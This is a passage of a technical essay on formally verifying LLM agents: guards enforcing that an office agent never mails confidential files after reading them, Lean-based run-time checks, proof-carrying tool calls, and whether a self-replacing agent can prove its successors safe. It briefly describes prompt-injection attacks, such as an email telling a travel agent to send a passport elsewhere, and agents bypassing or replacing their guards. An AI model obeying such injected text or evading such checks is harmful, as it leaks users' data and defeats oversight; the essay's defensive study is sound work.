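ATL handles an unpredictable LLM by modelling it as the opponent in a game. Higher-order logic instead allows statements that begin "for every agent g", because its variables can stand for functions and sets as well as individual objects. One can also define the other logics inside it, so a single proof can combine temporal reasoning with reasoning about files and recipients.

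### Functions and sets as objects

Most higher-order systems build on the *simple type theory* that Church published in 1940, in which every expression has a type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006) explains that the basic types are o, the type of truth values, and one or more types of individuals. For the office, the types of individuals could be person, file and text. If α and β are types, then α → β is the type of functions from α to β.

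A set is a function that returns a truth value. For example, Outside has type person → o, and Outside r is true if r is outside the office. The expression λr. (Outside r ∧ Approved r) stands for the function that returns true for approved outsiders and false for everyone else, so it is the set of approved outsiders.

"For all" is a function too. It takes a set whose members share a type and returns "true" if the set contains everything of that type. Each type has its own "for all", so quantifying over sets of files or over agents works like quantifying over files.

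The types also prevent Russell's paradox. Without them, λx. ¬(x x) would be the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and it would contain itself if and only if it did not. In simple type theory, x x is not well-formed, because a function of type α → o accepts only arguments of type α.

### The office agent as a function

Let a *history* be the finite list of everything the agent has seen and done so far: requests, approvals, the texts it has read and its own actions. An agent is then a function from histories to actions, and the guard is a function from agents to agents:

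```
agent      =  history → action
guard      :  agent → agent
guard g h  =  if permitted h (g h) then g h else idle
```

Here `g` stands for the LLM. The test `permitted h (g h)` checks that the guard's conditions hold and that any request to be answered is open. If the test fails, the guarded agent does nothing for one step.

An LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different actions. But for any fixed sequence of random draws, the LLM is a function g from histories to actions, so a theorem proved for every g holds whatever the draws are.

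Let c : file → text give the contents of the files, and let u list the owner's moves, each of which is a request, an approval or a wait. If the owner and the agent take turns, then g, c and u determine exactly one run, called run g c u. The runs of g form a set:

```
Runs g  =  λρ. ∃c ∃u (ρ = run g c u)
```

The ordering property is also a set of runs, and the theorem that the guard enforces it is

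```
∀g ∀ρ ( Runs (guard g) ρ  →  Ordering ρ )
```

The proof is the same induction as before, and it covers even functions that no computer could compute.

### What "true but unprovable" means

In *Completeness in the Theory of Types* (1950), Henkin distinguished two ways of interpreting function types. In a *standard model*, α → β contains every function from α to β. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some formulas are true in all standard models but have no proof, and this remains so whatever axioms are added, provided the axioms stay consistent and a program can list them. In a *general model*, α → β may contain only some of the functions, provided that every expression still has a value. Henkin proved that the formulas provable from the usual axioms are exactly those true in all general models.

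His proof builds a model out of the language. He starts from any consistent set of sentences and enlarges it until it settles every sentence. The individuals of the model are expressions, and two expressions count as the same individual if the enlarged set contains the sentence equating them. A function exists in the model only if some expression names it, so "for all properties" means "for all properties that have a name". There are only countably many expressions, so if there are infinitely many individuals, most functions are missing.

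For example, an unguarded agent might work through all possible derivations from the axioms of higher-order logic and arithmetic. If it ever finds a contradiction, it reads the salary file and mails it to a stranger. If the axioms are consistent, the agent never finds one, so it has the ordering property. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms then cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the agent has the property.

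Henkin's theorem then implies that there is a general model in which the agent does mail the file, at a "step" that comes after step 1, step 2 and every other ordinary step, much like the stray situations in the situation calculus. The claim is true of all real runs but unprovable, because it fails in an unintended interpretation that the axioms don't exclude. The theorem above proves the same agent safe inside the guard, whether or not the axioms are consistent.

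Such gaps seldom matter in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experience has shown the axioms to suffice for most purposes. The proof about the guard also works in general models, because it needs induction for only one property, and that property has a name.

### Secrecy as a claim about two runs

The secrecy property compares two runs that have the same owner's moves but different confidential files:

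```
Secrecy g  =  ∀c ∀c′ ∀u ( (NoApproval u ∧ SamePublic c c′)
                          → Out (run g c u) = Out (run g c′ u) )
```

SamePublic c c′ means that c and c′ agree on every non-confidential file. Out gives the messages that outsiders receive, with the step at which each arrives.

No property of single runs can replace the secrecy property. For example, three unguarded agents all read the salary file and then send the caterer one word. Agent A always sends "yes" and agent B always sends "no". Agent C sends "yes" if the director earns more than 100,000 and "no" otherwise. A and B have the secrecy property, and C does not. But every run of C is also a run of A or B. If secrecy meant that each run passes some test, every run of A and B would pass it, and so would every run of C. This holds for any test, so a more expressive logic of single runs would not help.

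*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a set of sets of runs. The paper describes a system by its set of runs, so a hyperproperty determines which whole systems are acceptable, rather than which individual runs are, as an ordinary property does. One of its ordinary properties is "no writing to the network after reading a file", which is close to the ordering property without approvals. Its hyperproperties include secrecy and a limit on the mean response time over all runs. The limit is not an ordinary property because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

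Temporal logic can express such claims if it has variables for runs. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced *HyperLTL*, which puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula and labels each proposition with a run. If there is only one possible message, the secrecy property becomes

```
∀π ∀π′ ( G (¬approve_π ∧ ¬approve_π′ ∧ (public_π ↔ public_π′))
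         → G (sendout_π ↔ sendout_π′) )
```

Here *public* stands for the requests and the contents of the public files. A realistic version needs a proposition for each possible input and message.

An algorithm can check a formula like this one by running two copies of the model side by side and checking an ordinary LTL formula on the pair. This squares the number of states, so the small office's two million states would become about four trillion. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reports that HyperLTL model checking is decidable for finite models, but that each switch between "for all runs" and "for some run" can add another exponential to the complexity. HyperLTL cannot express everything that temporal logics of knowledge can, but an extension that quantifies over propositions can.

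Random choices can make the formula false even though nothing has leaked. If the model lets the LLM choose freely, two runs with identical files can send different messages. Clarkson and colleagues also formalise a weaker requirement, *generalised noninterference*. For any two runs, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. A model in which the LLM may send anything at any time satisfies this easily.

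That result does not carry over to an actual LLM, which makes only some of those choices. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could do, yet it leaks the secret. Claims of the form "for all pairs of runs" remain true when a system loses some of its runs, so they are safer to prove about a model with unrestricted choices. The definition of Secrecy g avoids the problem because g fixes the random draws, so the two runs differ only in the confidential files.

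The definition also depends on what outsiders can observe. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that counts down from a secret number and so reveals it through its running time. Out would detect an agent that takes more steps when salaries are high, but not one that takes longer over each step.

### When the ordering property implies secrecy

The full guard makes secrecy trivial, so a weaker guard that checks only the flag is a better test case. This guard enforces the ordering property but lets the agent write to any outsider until the agent reads a confidential file.

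Take two runs of such an agent with the same owner's moves, no approvals and the same public files.

1. Before the agent reads a confidential file, it has seen the same things in both runs. Since g is a function of the history, it also acts in the same way.
2. If it ever reads a confidential file, it therefore does so at the same step in both runs, and outsiders have received the same messages until then.
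3. From that step on, the agent is blocked in both runs. No approval ends the block, so by the ordering property nothing more goes outside.

Outsiders therefore receive the same messages in both runs. The ordering property implies secrecy here only because the definition of a run includes three premises: confidential contents reach the agent only through read, the owner's moves do not depend on those contents, and outsiders receive only what the agent sends them.

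If the owner quotes a salary in a request, the agent can repeat it to the caterer without reading the file, which satisfies the ordering property but leaks the salary. Search previews of confidential files and notes saved from an earlier session can cause the same leak. Secrets can also leak if the agent sends a summary to a colleague who forwards it.

### Temporal logic inside higher-order logic

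In a *shallow embedding*, the operators of another logic are simply functions. Fix a run and let p and q be sets of positions in it, of type ℕ → o. Then G and W are

```
G p    =  λi. ∀j ( i ≤ j → p j )
p W q  =  λi. ∀j ( (i ≤ j ∧ ¬p j) → ∃k (i ≤ k ∧ k ≤ j ∧ q k) )
```

According to the second definition, p may fail only if q has already come. The laws of temporal logic are now ordinary theorems. For example, step 3 above used the law

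```
( (p W q) ∧ G ¬q )  →  G p
```

where p is "nothing goes outside" and q is "the owner approves". To prove it, suppose the left side holds at position i, and take any later position j. If p failed at j, then by the definition of W, q would hold at some position k between i and j. But G ¬q rules that out. So p holds at j, and since j was arbitrary, G p holds at i.

The knowledge operator K_owner has the same form as G, with "the owner considers j possible at i" in place of i ≤ j. The veto property also needs no special operator. A strategy is a function from histories to the owner's moves, so the property can be written as "there is a strategy s such that, for every agent g, nothing goes outside".

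In a *deep embedding*, formulas are data, and a separate function defines when they are true:

```
formula  ::=  Atom a | Not φ | And φ ψ | Always φ | WeakUntil φ ψ

sat ρ i (Always φ)  =  ∀j ( i ≤ j → sat ρ j φ )
```

A shallow embedding is usually better for proving that an agent has a particular property, because the tools for higher-order logic can work on the unfolded definitions. But it has no type for "LTL formula". The function λi. ∀j p(i + 2j), which means that p holds at every second step, has the same type as G p, although no LTL formula expresses it. Proving that no formula expresses it requires a deep embedding, in which variables can range over formulas and proofs can use induction on a formula's structure. Proving that a monitor or a model checker gives the right verdict for every formula also requires a deep embedding.

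In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) shows how to use deep and shallow embeddings side by side, with automated proofs that they agree. He illustrates the method with a simple propositional modal logic. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends it to a logic with quantifiers over objects, using one deep and two shallow embeddings. Benzmüller and Paulson's earlier embedding of higher-order modal logic had no deep counterpart and no machine-checked proof of such agreement. Checking that the embeddings agree catches a mistake in one definition, but not a mistake they all share.

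Tools for higher-order logic can automate much of the reasoning about such embeddings. Steen and Fuenmayor (2021), in *A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic*, encoded a theory of which arguments one can accept together when some of them attack others. They used Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is software for building proofs that a small program called the kernel then checks. Its tool Sledgehammer, which passes problems to automatic provers, found most of their proofs, and its counterexample finder Nitpick refuted most of the false statements. Simple types caused some inconvenience because they include no type for "the arguments in this particular debate", so many definitions needed an extra parameter for the set of arguments under discussion.

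### Agents and planners verified in Isabelle/HOL

In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen verified an agent written in GOAL, a language introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. A GOAL agent stores its beliefs and goals as formulas and uses rules to choose its actions. Jensen's agent has to fetch one block and has five actions: go to the room, go to the block, pick it up, return to the drop zone and put it down. He proved that, from its starting beliefs, the agent eventually believes it has collected the block.

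Jensen defines the agent as a set of fair runs, in which every action occurs again and again but has no effect when its condition is false. He represents temporal formulas as data, as in a deep embedding. To prove that a state φ leads to a state ψ, he shows that every action taken in φ either preserves φ or brings about ψ, and that at least one action brings about ψ. Fairness guarantees that this action eventually occurs. Five such steps, one for each action, take the agent to its goal. Jensen also had to prove that the descriptions of the actions are consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction.

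The general framework took about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100, or about 220 per action. Jensen describes the proofs as tedious. The logic is propositional and covers only one agent. In the example, only one action is useful in each state, so a model checker could settle the same question without a handwritten proof. The example shows that the method is feasible, but not yet that it is worth the effort for an agent this small.

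The proof also starts from a logical description of the agent, not from its code. Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* describes how to translate GOAL code into this form, but the translation was not fully automatic. The translation assumes that only the agent changes the world, that actions have predictable, immediate results, and that the agent knows the full initial situation. The office agent does not meet the first assumption, because its owner's requests also change the world.

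A proof can also cover code that runs. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021) verified the main parts of a planner in Isabelle/HOL. Their encoder turns the question "is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a propositional formula. A separate SAT solver looks for truth values that satisfy the formula, and a decoder turns these into a plan. Abdulaziz and Kurz proved that the formula can be satisfied if a plan of that length exists, and that every plan the decoder returns is valid. Isabelle/HOL can then export the verified functions as executable code.

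Checking each plan with a validator would be easier, but it would not catch a planner that wrongly reports that no plan exists. Proofs that no plan exists can be so long that checking them takes as much work as planning. Abdulaziz and Kurz compared their planner with Madagascar, a leading unverified planner, and found that Madagascar sometimes wrongly reported that there was no plan. Their encoder was about ten times slower than Madagascar. They still had to trust the code that reads and writes files, and a faulty SAT solver could cause their planner to miss a plan, though verified solvers exist.

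### Do agents' beliefs need higher-order logic?

Higher-order logic may also be useful inside an agent, as the language of its beliefs. Lloyd and Ng, in *Declarative Programming for Agent Applications*, argue that an agent has to represent what others believe, what was true earlier and how uncertain it is. Modal operators can handle belief and time, but propositional modal logic is too weak to say much about the things believed. Uncertainty is their main reason for going to higher-order logic, because a probability distribution is a function and can therefore be an ordinary value. Suppose the owner asks the office agent to write to "the accountant". Its belief about who that is could be

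```
λr. if r = auditor then 0.9 else if r = bank then 0.1 else 0
```

Other functions can take this function as an argument, for example to compute an average or compare today's belief with yesterday's. In one of Lloyd and Ng's examples, the agent has a distribution for a commodity's price at each of several times and works out whether the mean price ever fell.

First-order logic is arguably enough. We can treat each distribution as an object d and introduce a function prob(d, r) for the probability it gives to r. We can treat sets and functions as objects in the same way. Under Henkin's semantics this loses nothing in principle, because a general model is already a first-order structure with several kinds of objects, satisfying axioms which guarantee that every definable function exists. The first-order version is also easier to automate. A higher-order prover may have to construct a function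 or a property, such as the right P for an induction, while a first-order prover only has to find suitable terms. Sledgehammer relies partly on first-order provers.

But translating everything into first-order logic by hand is laborious, and someone has to choose which of the infinitely many existence axioms to include. Lloyd and Ng's argument for higher-order logic is mainly about convenience, since it lets them handle uncertainty without extra machinery. That convenience seems most useful to someone proving a theorem about every agent g, because they only have to state it once. An agent that reasons while it works needs quick answers, so a first-order fragment is probably better for it. Lloyd and Ng's own language, Bach, mostly computes with equations and uses theorem proving only occasionally.

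## Dependent type theory: agents and their guarantees as typed programs

Types in dependent type theory can mention particular values, which types in higher-order logic cannot. A function `send` can therefore take a message, a person and a proof that the agent may send that message to that person in the current state. A program that omits the proof does not compile. In higher-order logic, `send` can take the message and the person, but a separate theorem has to show that the message is allowed.

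### Propositions as types

The usual first example is a list whose type includes its length. Ranalter, Kaliszyk and Rabe (2026), in *Polymorphism Meets DHOL*, write vec α n for the type of lists of n items of type α. The function that joins two lists then has the type

```
++  :  vec α n → vec α m → vec α (n + m)
```

and a faulty version that drops an item does not type-check. Such types also remove the inconvenience that Steen and Fuenmayor met in Isabelle/HOL, because "the arguments in this particular debate" can now be a type that depends on the debate.

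A proposition can be a type too. Its terms are its proofs, and a false proposition is a type without terms.

| Proposition | A proof of it is |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A → B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| ∀x B(x) | a function that turns any x into a proof of B(x) |
| ∃x B(x) | a pair of some particular x and a proof of B(x) |

In dependent type theory, the function that takes a pair and returns its second component is a proof of (A ∧ B) → B. A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof by computing the term's type and comparing it with the proposition, much as a compiler type-checks a program.

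### A send action that demands evidence

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant based on dependent types. In Lean, the office agent's actions could look like this:

```
def Allowed (s : State) (r : Person) : Prop :=
  Outside r → (s.flag = false ∧ r ∈ s.approved)

inductive Action (s : State) where
  | request (q : Query)
  | approve (r : Person)
  | read    (f : File)
  | answer  (q : Query) (h : q ∈ s.requests)
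  | send    (m : Text) (r : Person) (h : Allowed s r)
```

Action s is the type of actions possible in state s. If next s a is the state after action a, the finite runs that end in a given state also form a type:

```
inductive Run : State → Type where
  | start : Run init
  | step  : Run s → (a : Action s) → Run (next s a)
```

The run approve(bank), read(salaries), send(m, bank) is not a term of this type. The flag is true after the second action, so the evidence h for the third would have to yield a proof of true = false, and that type is empty.

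The ordering property is about the history and not the flag, so it still needs a proof by induction over runs. One induction shows that the flag is up at the end of a run exactly when the agent is blocked. A second proves

```
theorem ordering (ρ : Run s) : Safe ρ
```

where Safe ρ means that no step of ρ sent anything outside while the agent was blocked. Only the case of send takes any work. Suppose ρ is safe and the next action is send m r h, with r outside. Applying h to the proof that r is outside gives s.flag = false, and by the first induction the agent is not blocked. The other half of h, r ∈ s.approved, gives the recipient property.

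This adapts the earlier proof about the flag so that every call to `send`, anywhere in the program, needs evidence. The theorem in higher-order logic was about `guard g` and did not cover calls to `send` made elsewhere without the guard. The secrecy and veto properties carry over from higher-order logic almost unchanged, since dependent type theory can also quantify over functions and sets.

### Where the evidence comes from when an LLM chooses

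An LLM produces text, such as a request to send a summary to the auditor, and this text contains no proof. Ordinary code has to parse it and run a test:

```
def check (s : State) : Call → Option (Action s)
  | .send m r => if h : Allowed s r then some (.send m r h) else none
  | ...
```

In the "then" branch, h is a proof that the test succeeded. The program returns either an action with its evidence, or nothing. The theorem is therefore about the guarded program and holds whatever the LLM outputs.

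Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a run-time check of this kind. The LLM makes ordinary tool calls and never writes Lean. Before each call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the database and evaluates rules about the current state and the past. Its operators include ONCE (a matching event has occurred) and SINCE (a condition has held ever since some event). With these, the condition for sending something outside would be

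```
¬ ONCE readconf  ∨  (¬readconf SINCE approve)
```

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call exactly when the rules hold under a separately defined temporal semantics and evaluating them produces no error. Lean checks this proof when it compiles the rules, so individual calls need no new proofs. Missing data count as an error, so a file without a label could not pass as "not confidential".

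They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Without the check, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid; with it, they executed none, as the theorem predicts. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the check denied calls without giving a reason. When it told the agent which rule the call broke, success was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop.

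LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections, from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the agents had no permission to write anything, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely need writes. On these tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and legitimate success stayed at about 75%. A check on tool calls also cannot stop harm in the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, attacks that cause harm this way still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard.

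In the type of actions above, `approve` requires no evidence, so the theorem protects the owner only if the LLM cannot issue approvals itself, as with Agent-C's record of confirmations. The system must still convert what a person says into a record of consent. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate model call stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and its mistakes could create false consent.

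*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) uses types to prevent this kind of forgery. The type of verified claims has a single constructor, which requires a record that only the runtime can create, after a real tool call. The LLM writes the proof but cannot add axioms. A question such as "which state has the highest rate?" becomes an existential proposition. A proof of that proposition pairs an answer with its evidence, and the system reads the answer from the first component.

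Ren's system answered all 120 questions about tables correctly when it had correct formal versions of them. The same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. When an LLM had to formalise the questions itself, Claude Sonnet got 3.3% of them wrong and Claude Opus got 1.7% wrong.

### Asking the agent for the proof

A run-time test works only for conditions that a program can decide at run time. For harder conditions, the agent can supply a proof. Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) attached a safety proof to a whole program, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) attaches one to each tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the proof must establish, checks it, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The proof must show that the contract's conditions hold throughout the call, whatever the tool returns and whatever the state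 of anything the agent cannot see.

In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address. To do so, the agent would have to prove that the call obeys these limits. That statement is false, so the agent cannot find a proof and the call never runs, even if the Airlock does not recognise the email as an attack.

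This adds little for the ordering property, since the guard only has to check a flag and a list. It is more useful for a budget with uncertain fees, where many sequences of payments are safe and a simple rule, such as a cap on each payment, would forbid some of them. However, the agent cannot take even a safe action until it finds a proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved their guarantee for every agent, including malicious ones. It assumes that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock and that the tool descriptions are accurate. Some conditions also depend on judgements, such as the hotel ratings, which come from an LLM that both parties chose in advance. The contract treats these ratings as true.

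LeanGuard can also look for a proof on the agent's behalf. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent asks to spend 70, its search can propose spending 40 instead and prove that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues have tried this only on recorded denials, so its effect on a working agent is unknown.

### Agents that never stop

A post on the Lean blog explains why Lean does not accept every recursive function. A function might try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number that passes some test, and then return a value of type α. If no number passes, the function runs forever, but a call to it still has type α. If Lean accepted the function and α were the proposition 1 = 0, the call would count as a proof that 1 = 0.

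Lean therefore normally requires a reason why the recursion ends. Each call may work on a smaller part of the data, or some measure may decrease with every call. The main loop of an agent has neither. According to the Lean language reference, a programmer can mark such a function "partial". It then compiles and runs, but the kernel treats it as a black box. One could still prove theorems about `check` and `next`, but a person would have to read the loop to confirm that it performs no action without them. (Compiled code can also differ from the verified definitions if someone has replaced a function with a faulty faster version.)

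Another option is to limit the loop to n steps. Recursion on n terminates, and a theorem proved for every n covers all finite runs. This is enough to prove the ordering and recipient properties, but not the response property.

*Coinductive* types contain infinite objects. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, use them to represent programs in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. An interaction tree has three kinds of node:

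- Ret r stops with the result r.
- Tau t takes a silent step and continues as t.
- Vis e k performs the visible event e and continues as k x, where x is the environment's reply.

The office agent becomes a tree without any Ret:

```
CoFixpoint office (s : State) : itree Event void :=
  Vis Next (fun x =>
    match check s x with
    | Some a => Vis (Do a) (fun _ => office (next s a))
    | None   => office s
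    end).
```

The event Next returns either a move by the owner or a proposal from the LLM. The program never returns, so its return type, void, is empty.

Rocq requires *productivity* instead of termination, meaning that a finite amount of computation must always reveal the next node. It enforces this by checking that every recursive call is inside a constructor, and here both calls are inside a Vis. A program that computes forever without any visible event also passes, as long as each round adds a Tau. Because Rocq checks only the form of the code, assembling a large program from parts is awkward. Xia and colleagues therefore provide operators for loops and recursion, so that users rarely have to write coinductive proofs themselves.

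Until recently, interaction trees had no general language for temporal properties, and users had to define each one by hand. *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (Yang, Yin and Chen, 2026) adds the LTL operators and rules for deriving a program's properties from those of its parts. These operators alone could not express "the program eventually frees every memory location it allocates and never uses a freed one", so Yang and colleagues also allow a function that turns each event into a requirement on the future. For the office agent, this function could turn request(q) into F answer(q), so that each request has its own formula even if the number of requests is unlimited. Proving that the agent eventually answers every request would still need a fairness assumption, because a tree satisfies a specification only if all its branches do.

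Lean has a version of these trees in *HITrees* (2025), which defines them inductively instead.

### Two notions of equality

Because types contain values, the kernel often has to check whether two types are the same. If both compute to the same expression, they are *definitionally* equal, and the kernel accepts one in place of the other. If their equality is only a theorem, it is *propositional*, and the programmer has to convert one into the other explicitly.

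Suppose h proves Allowed s r, and the agent answers a request before it sends its message. Answering doesn't change the flag or the approved list, so "allowed in the new state" computes to "allowed in s", and h also proves that r is allowed in the new state. Suppose instead that the agent reads a file f. The new flag is "up in s, or f is confidential". For an unknown f, this does not compute to the old flag, even if we have a proof that f is not confidential. We have to use that proof to convert h into a proof for the new state.

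One such conversion is easy, but many accumulate in a large program. How a function is defined also matters. Its defining equation holds by computation if the recursion follows the structure of the data, but is generally only a theorem if the recursion relies on a decreasing measure.

Ranalter and colleagues avoid conversions by treating provably equal types as equal. Type checking can then require theorem proving, which makes it undecidable. For example, stating that joining lists is associative involves comparing a list of length (n + m) + k with one of length n + (m + k), so the checker must first prove that addition is associative. They translate such problems into ordinary higher-order logic, which has strong automatic provers.

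The same question arises for interaction trees. Two programs that differ only by a few silent steps behave alike, but their trees are different terms. Xia and colleagues define an equivalence that ignores finite stretches of silent steps, and reason with it in place of equality. *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq* (2026) proves, for a different construction, that trees with matching behaviour are equal.

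### Lean4Agent: contracts between an LLM's steps

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to check *workflows*, the lists of steps that an LLM agent is to follow, such as "reproduce the bug", "fix it" and "test the fix". The checks come in three layers:

1. Structure: for example, every variable that a step reads must already have a value.
2. Meaning: each step has preconditions and postconditions, and what earlier steps establish must guarantee each precondition. In one faulty workflow, a step expects "passages" and a "summary", but the step before it produces only "snippets".
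3. Execution: after a run, Lean, Python code and an LLM judge determine which steps met their postconditions.

The second layer depends on the assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's preconditions hold, *some* outcome of the step satisfies its postconditions. Passing therefore shows only that a workflow could succeed if every step went well, which is the kind of claim that CTL expresses with E. A guarantee would require every outcome to satisfy the postconditions, and no LLM meets that standard for a step like "fix the bug".

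The Lean version of LLMExec has a further problem:

```
axiom llmExecAxiom (node) (env) (h : node.precond env) :
  ∃ env', node.postcond env env'
```

The axiom covers every definable step, including one with an impossible postcondition. For that step, the axiom asserts that an impossible state exists, and Lean can prove anything from this contradiction. Limiting the axiom to achievable postconditions would make it consistent but trivial, because it includes nothing about what the LLM does. A useful version would need a relation between each step and the states the LLM can produce. Comparing one step's conditions with the next step's can still catch mistakes like the missing "summary", since this check does not need the axiom.

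To test whether the second layer matters in practice, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. They picked three that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five LLMs on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Agents solved 58.27% of the problems with the passing workflows and 43.47% with the failing ones.

This is a correlation between three workflows and three others, which may have differed in many ways. Some of the rules also encode design advice. On a second benchmark, which asks questions about AI papers, 21 of 40 workflows failed. Only 8 failed after Wang and colleagues dropped the rules about the workflow as a whole, such as the rule that it must judge all answer options the same way.

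A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, though it covers only one workflow. That workflow failed the check because its steps could not see the earlier conversation. Giving them access made it pass and raised the share of problems solved from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

An LLM also writes the preconditions and postconditions. Wang and colleagues inspected all 1,460 in the 12 workflows from their two main tests and found 36 (2.5%) faulty, nearly all too permissive. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed.

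### Do agents need dependent types?

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, turn the same kind of conditions into rewards for training agents. The agent first writes a plan. Another LLM translates the plan into stages with conditions and assigns each step of the agent's run to a stage. A stage earns a reward if its postcondition holds, in addition to the reward for solving the task. The LLM's part in this is less reliable than in Lean4Agent:

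| What the LLM does | Items checked | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the conditions | 32,295 conditions | 8.03% |
| Assigns steps to stages | 20,235 steps | 6.21% |
| Judges whether a stage succeeded | 5,912 stages | 4.84% |

Claude Fable 5.1 did this checking, and the researchers found one mistake in the 180 verdicts they reviewed. Despite such errors, the trained models scored an average of 9.89 percentage points higher across three benchmarks than the models they started from. This is evidence for rewarding stages, but not for the language the conditions are written in.

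The paper's appendix makes a separate argument for dependent types, and parts of it are too strong. One claim is that LTL cannot express that a later test run matches every edit. If "matches" means only that some test follows each edit, LTL can express it:

```
G (edit → F test)
```

LTL cannot express that each edit has a later test *of its own*. Every LTL formula over finite runs has an equivalent automaton with some finite number k of states. Among the k + 1 possible beginnings with 0, 1, 2, …, k edits, two must leave the automaton in the same state. Call their numbers of edits i and j, with i < j. If i tests follow, the automaton must accept both runs or reject both, even though only the run with i edits has enough tests.

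The appendix's further objection that LTL cannot relate values in different states holds for propositional LTL, but not for the first-order temporal logics used for the recipient property. Its objection to SMT solvers such as Z3 is sounder, since they generally cannot carry out the induction needed to prove claims about all runs. But the rewards concern only finite runs that have already happened, and checking those requires no induction.

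Wang, Friedland and colleagues note that Lean can host temporal logic and other formalisms in one system and avoids Russell's paradox. Higher-order logic also does both.

The main remaining advantage of dependent types is that they tie a program to its proof. In Isabelle/HOL, one would usually write the office agent first and then prove that it checks before it sends. In Lean, `send` can require evidence of the check, so that code without it does not compile. This is probably most useful when people or LLMs keep changing the code, because any new code that sends mail through `send` must also supply the evidence.

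## Proving that a successor agent can be trusted

The type of `send` protects the owner only as long as the agent keeps that type. Suppose the office agent can replace its whole program, including the guard, and installs a new program only after checking a proof that the new program is safe. The succession property requires the agent to be able to prove that every program it installs this way, and every program those programs install in turn, will respect the ordering property.

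Let T be the theory in which the agent writes its proofs, such as Peano arithmetic or higher-order logic. Let Safe(p) mean that neither program p nor any later successor ever breaks the ordering property. Under the replacement rule, the agent installs q only with a proof in T of Safe(q). Because an LLM proposes the programs and the proofs, the agent in the formal model can install any q for which such a proof exists.

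### Safety and consistency

To reason about this rule, T must be able to express "T proves Safe(q)". Gödel showed how to do this by coding formulas and proofs, which are finite strings of symbols, as numbers, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. The *provability predicate* □φ abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □φ, a sentence that the theory can use in its own proofs, from "T proves φ", which is our statement about the theory. Propositional temporal logics and ATL cannot code proofs as numbers, so they cannot state the succession property.

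The sentence Con(T), short for ¬□(0 = 1), expresses that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

This already rules out the succession property, because the safety of the office agent is equivalent to Con(T):

1. Suppose T is consistent, but a breach occurs. The guard stops the agent's own forbidden messages, so the agent must have installed a program q that led to the breach, directly or through a successor. It had a proof in T of Safe(q). But the breach came after finitely many steps, so T can also prove ¬Safe(q) by retracing them. T would then be inconsistent after all.
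2. Suppose T is inconsistent. It then proves everything, including the safety of a program that mails the salary file to a stranger. The agent may install that program, so the agent is not safe.

Both arguments can be carried out in T, so if T proved that the agent is safe, it would also prove its own consistency, which no consistent T can do. If T is consistent, the agent is safe, but it cannot prove its own safety in T.

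### Löb's theorem

Step 1 works only because any violation of the ordering property shows up in a finite run. To trust a successor's proof that it will eventually answer every request, the agent needs more than consistency. It needs a *reflection principle*, □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

Löb's theorem (1955) limits such principles: if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The proof uses three rules:

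- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (b) T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Gödel's methods supply such a sentence for any φ.

```
1.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)         choice of ψ
2.  □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)       from 1, by (a) and (b)
3.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)      from 2, by (b)
4.  □ψ → □φ              from 3, by (c)
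5.  □φ → φ               assumption
6.  □ψ → φ               from 4 and 5
7.  ψ                    from 6 and 1
8.  □ψ                   from 7, by (a)
9.  φ                    from 6 and 8
```

Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1.

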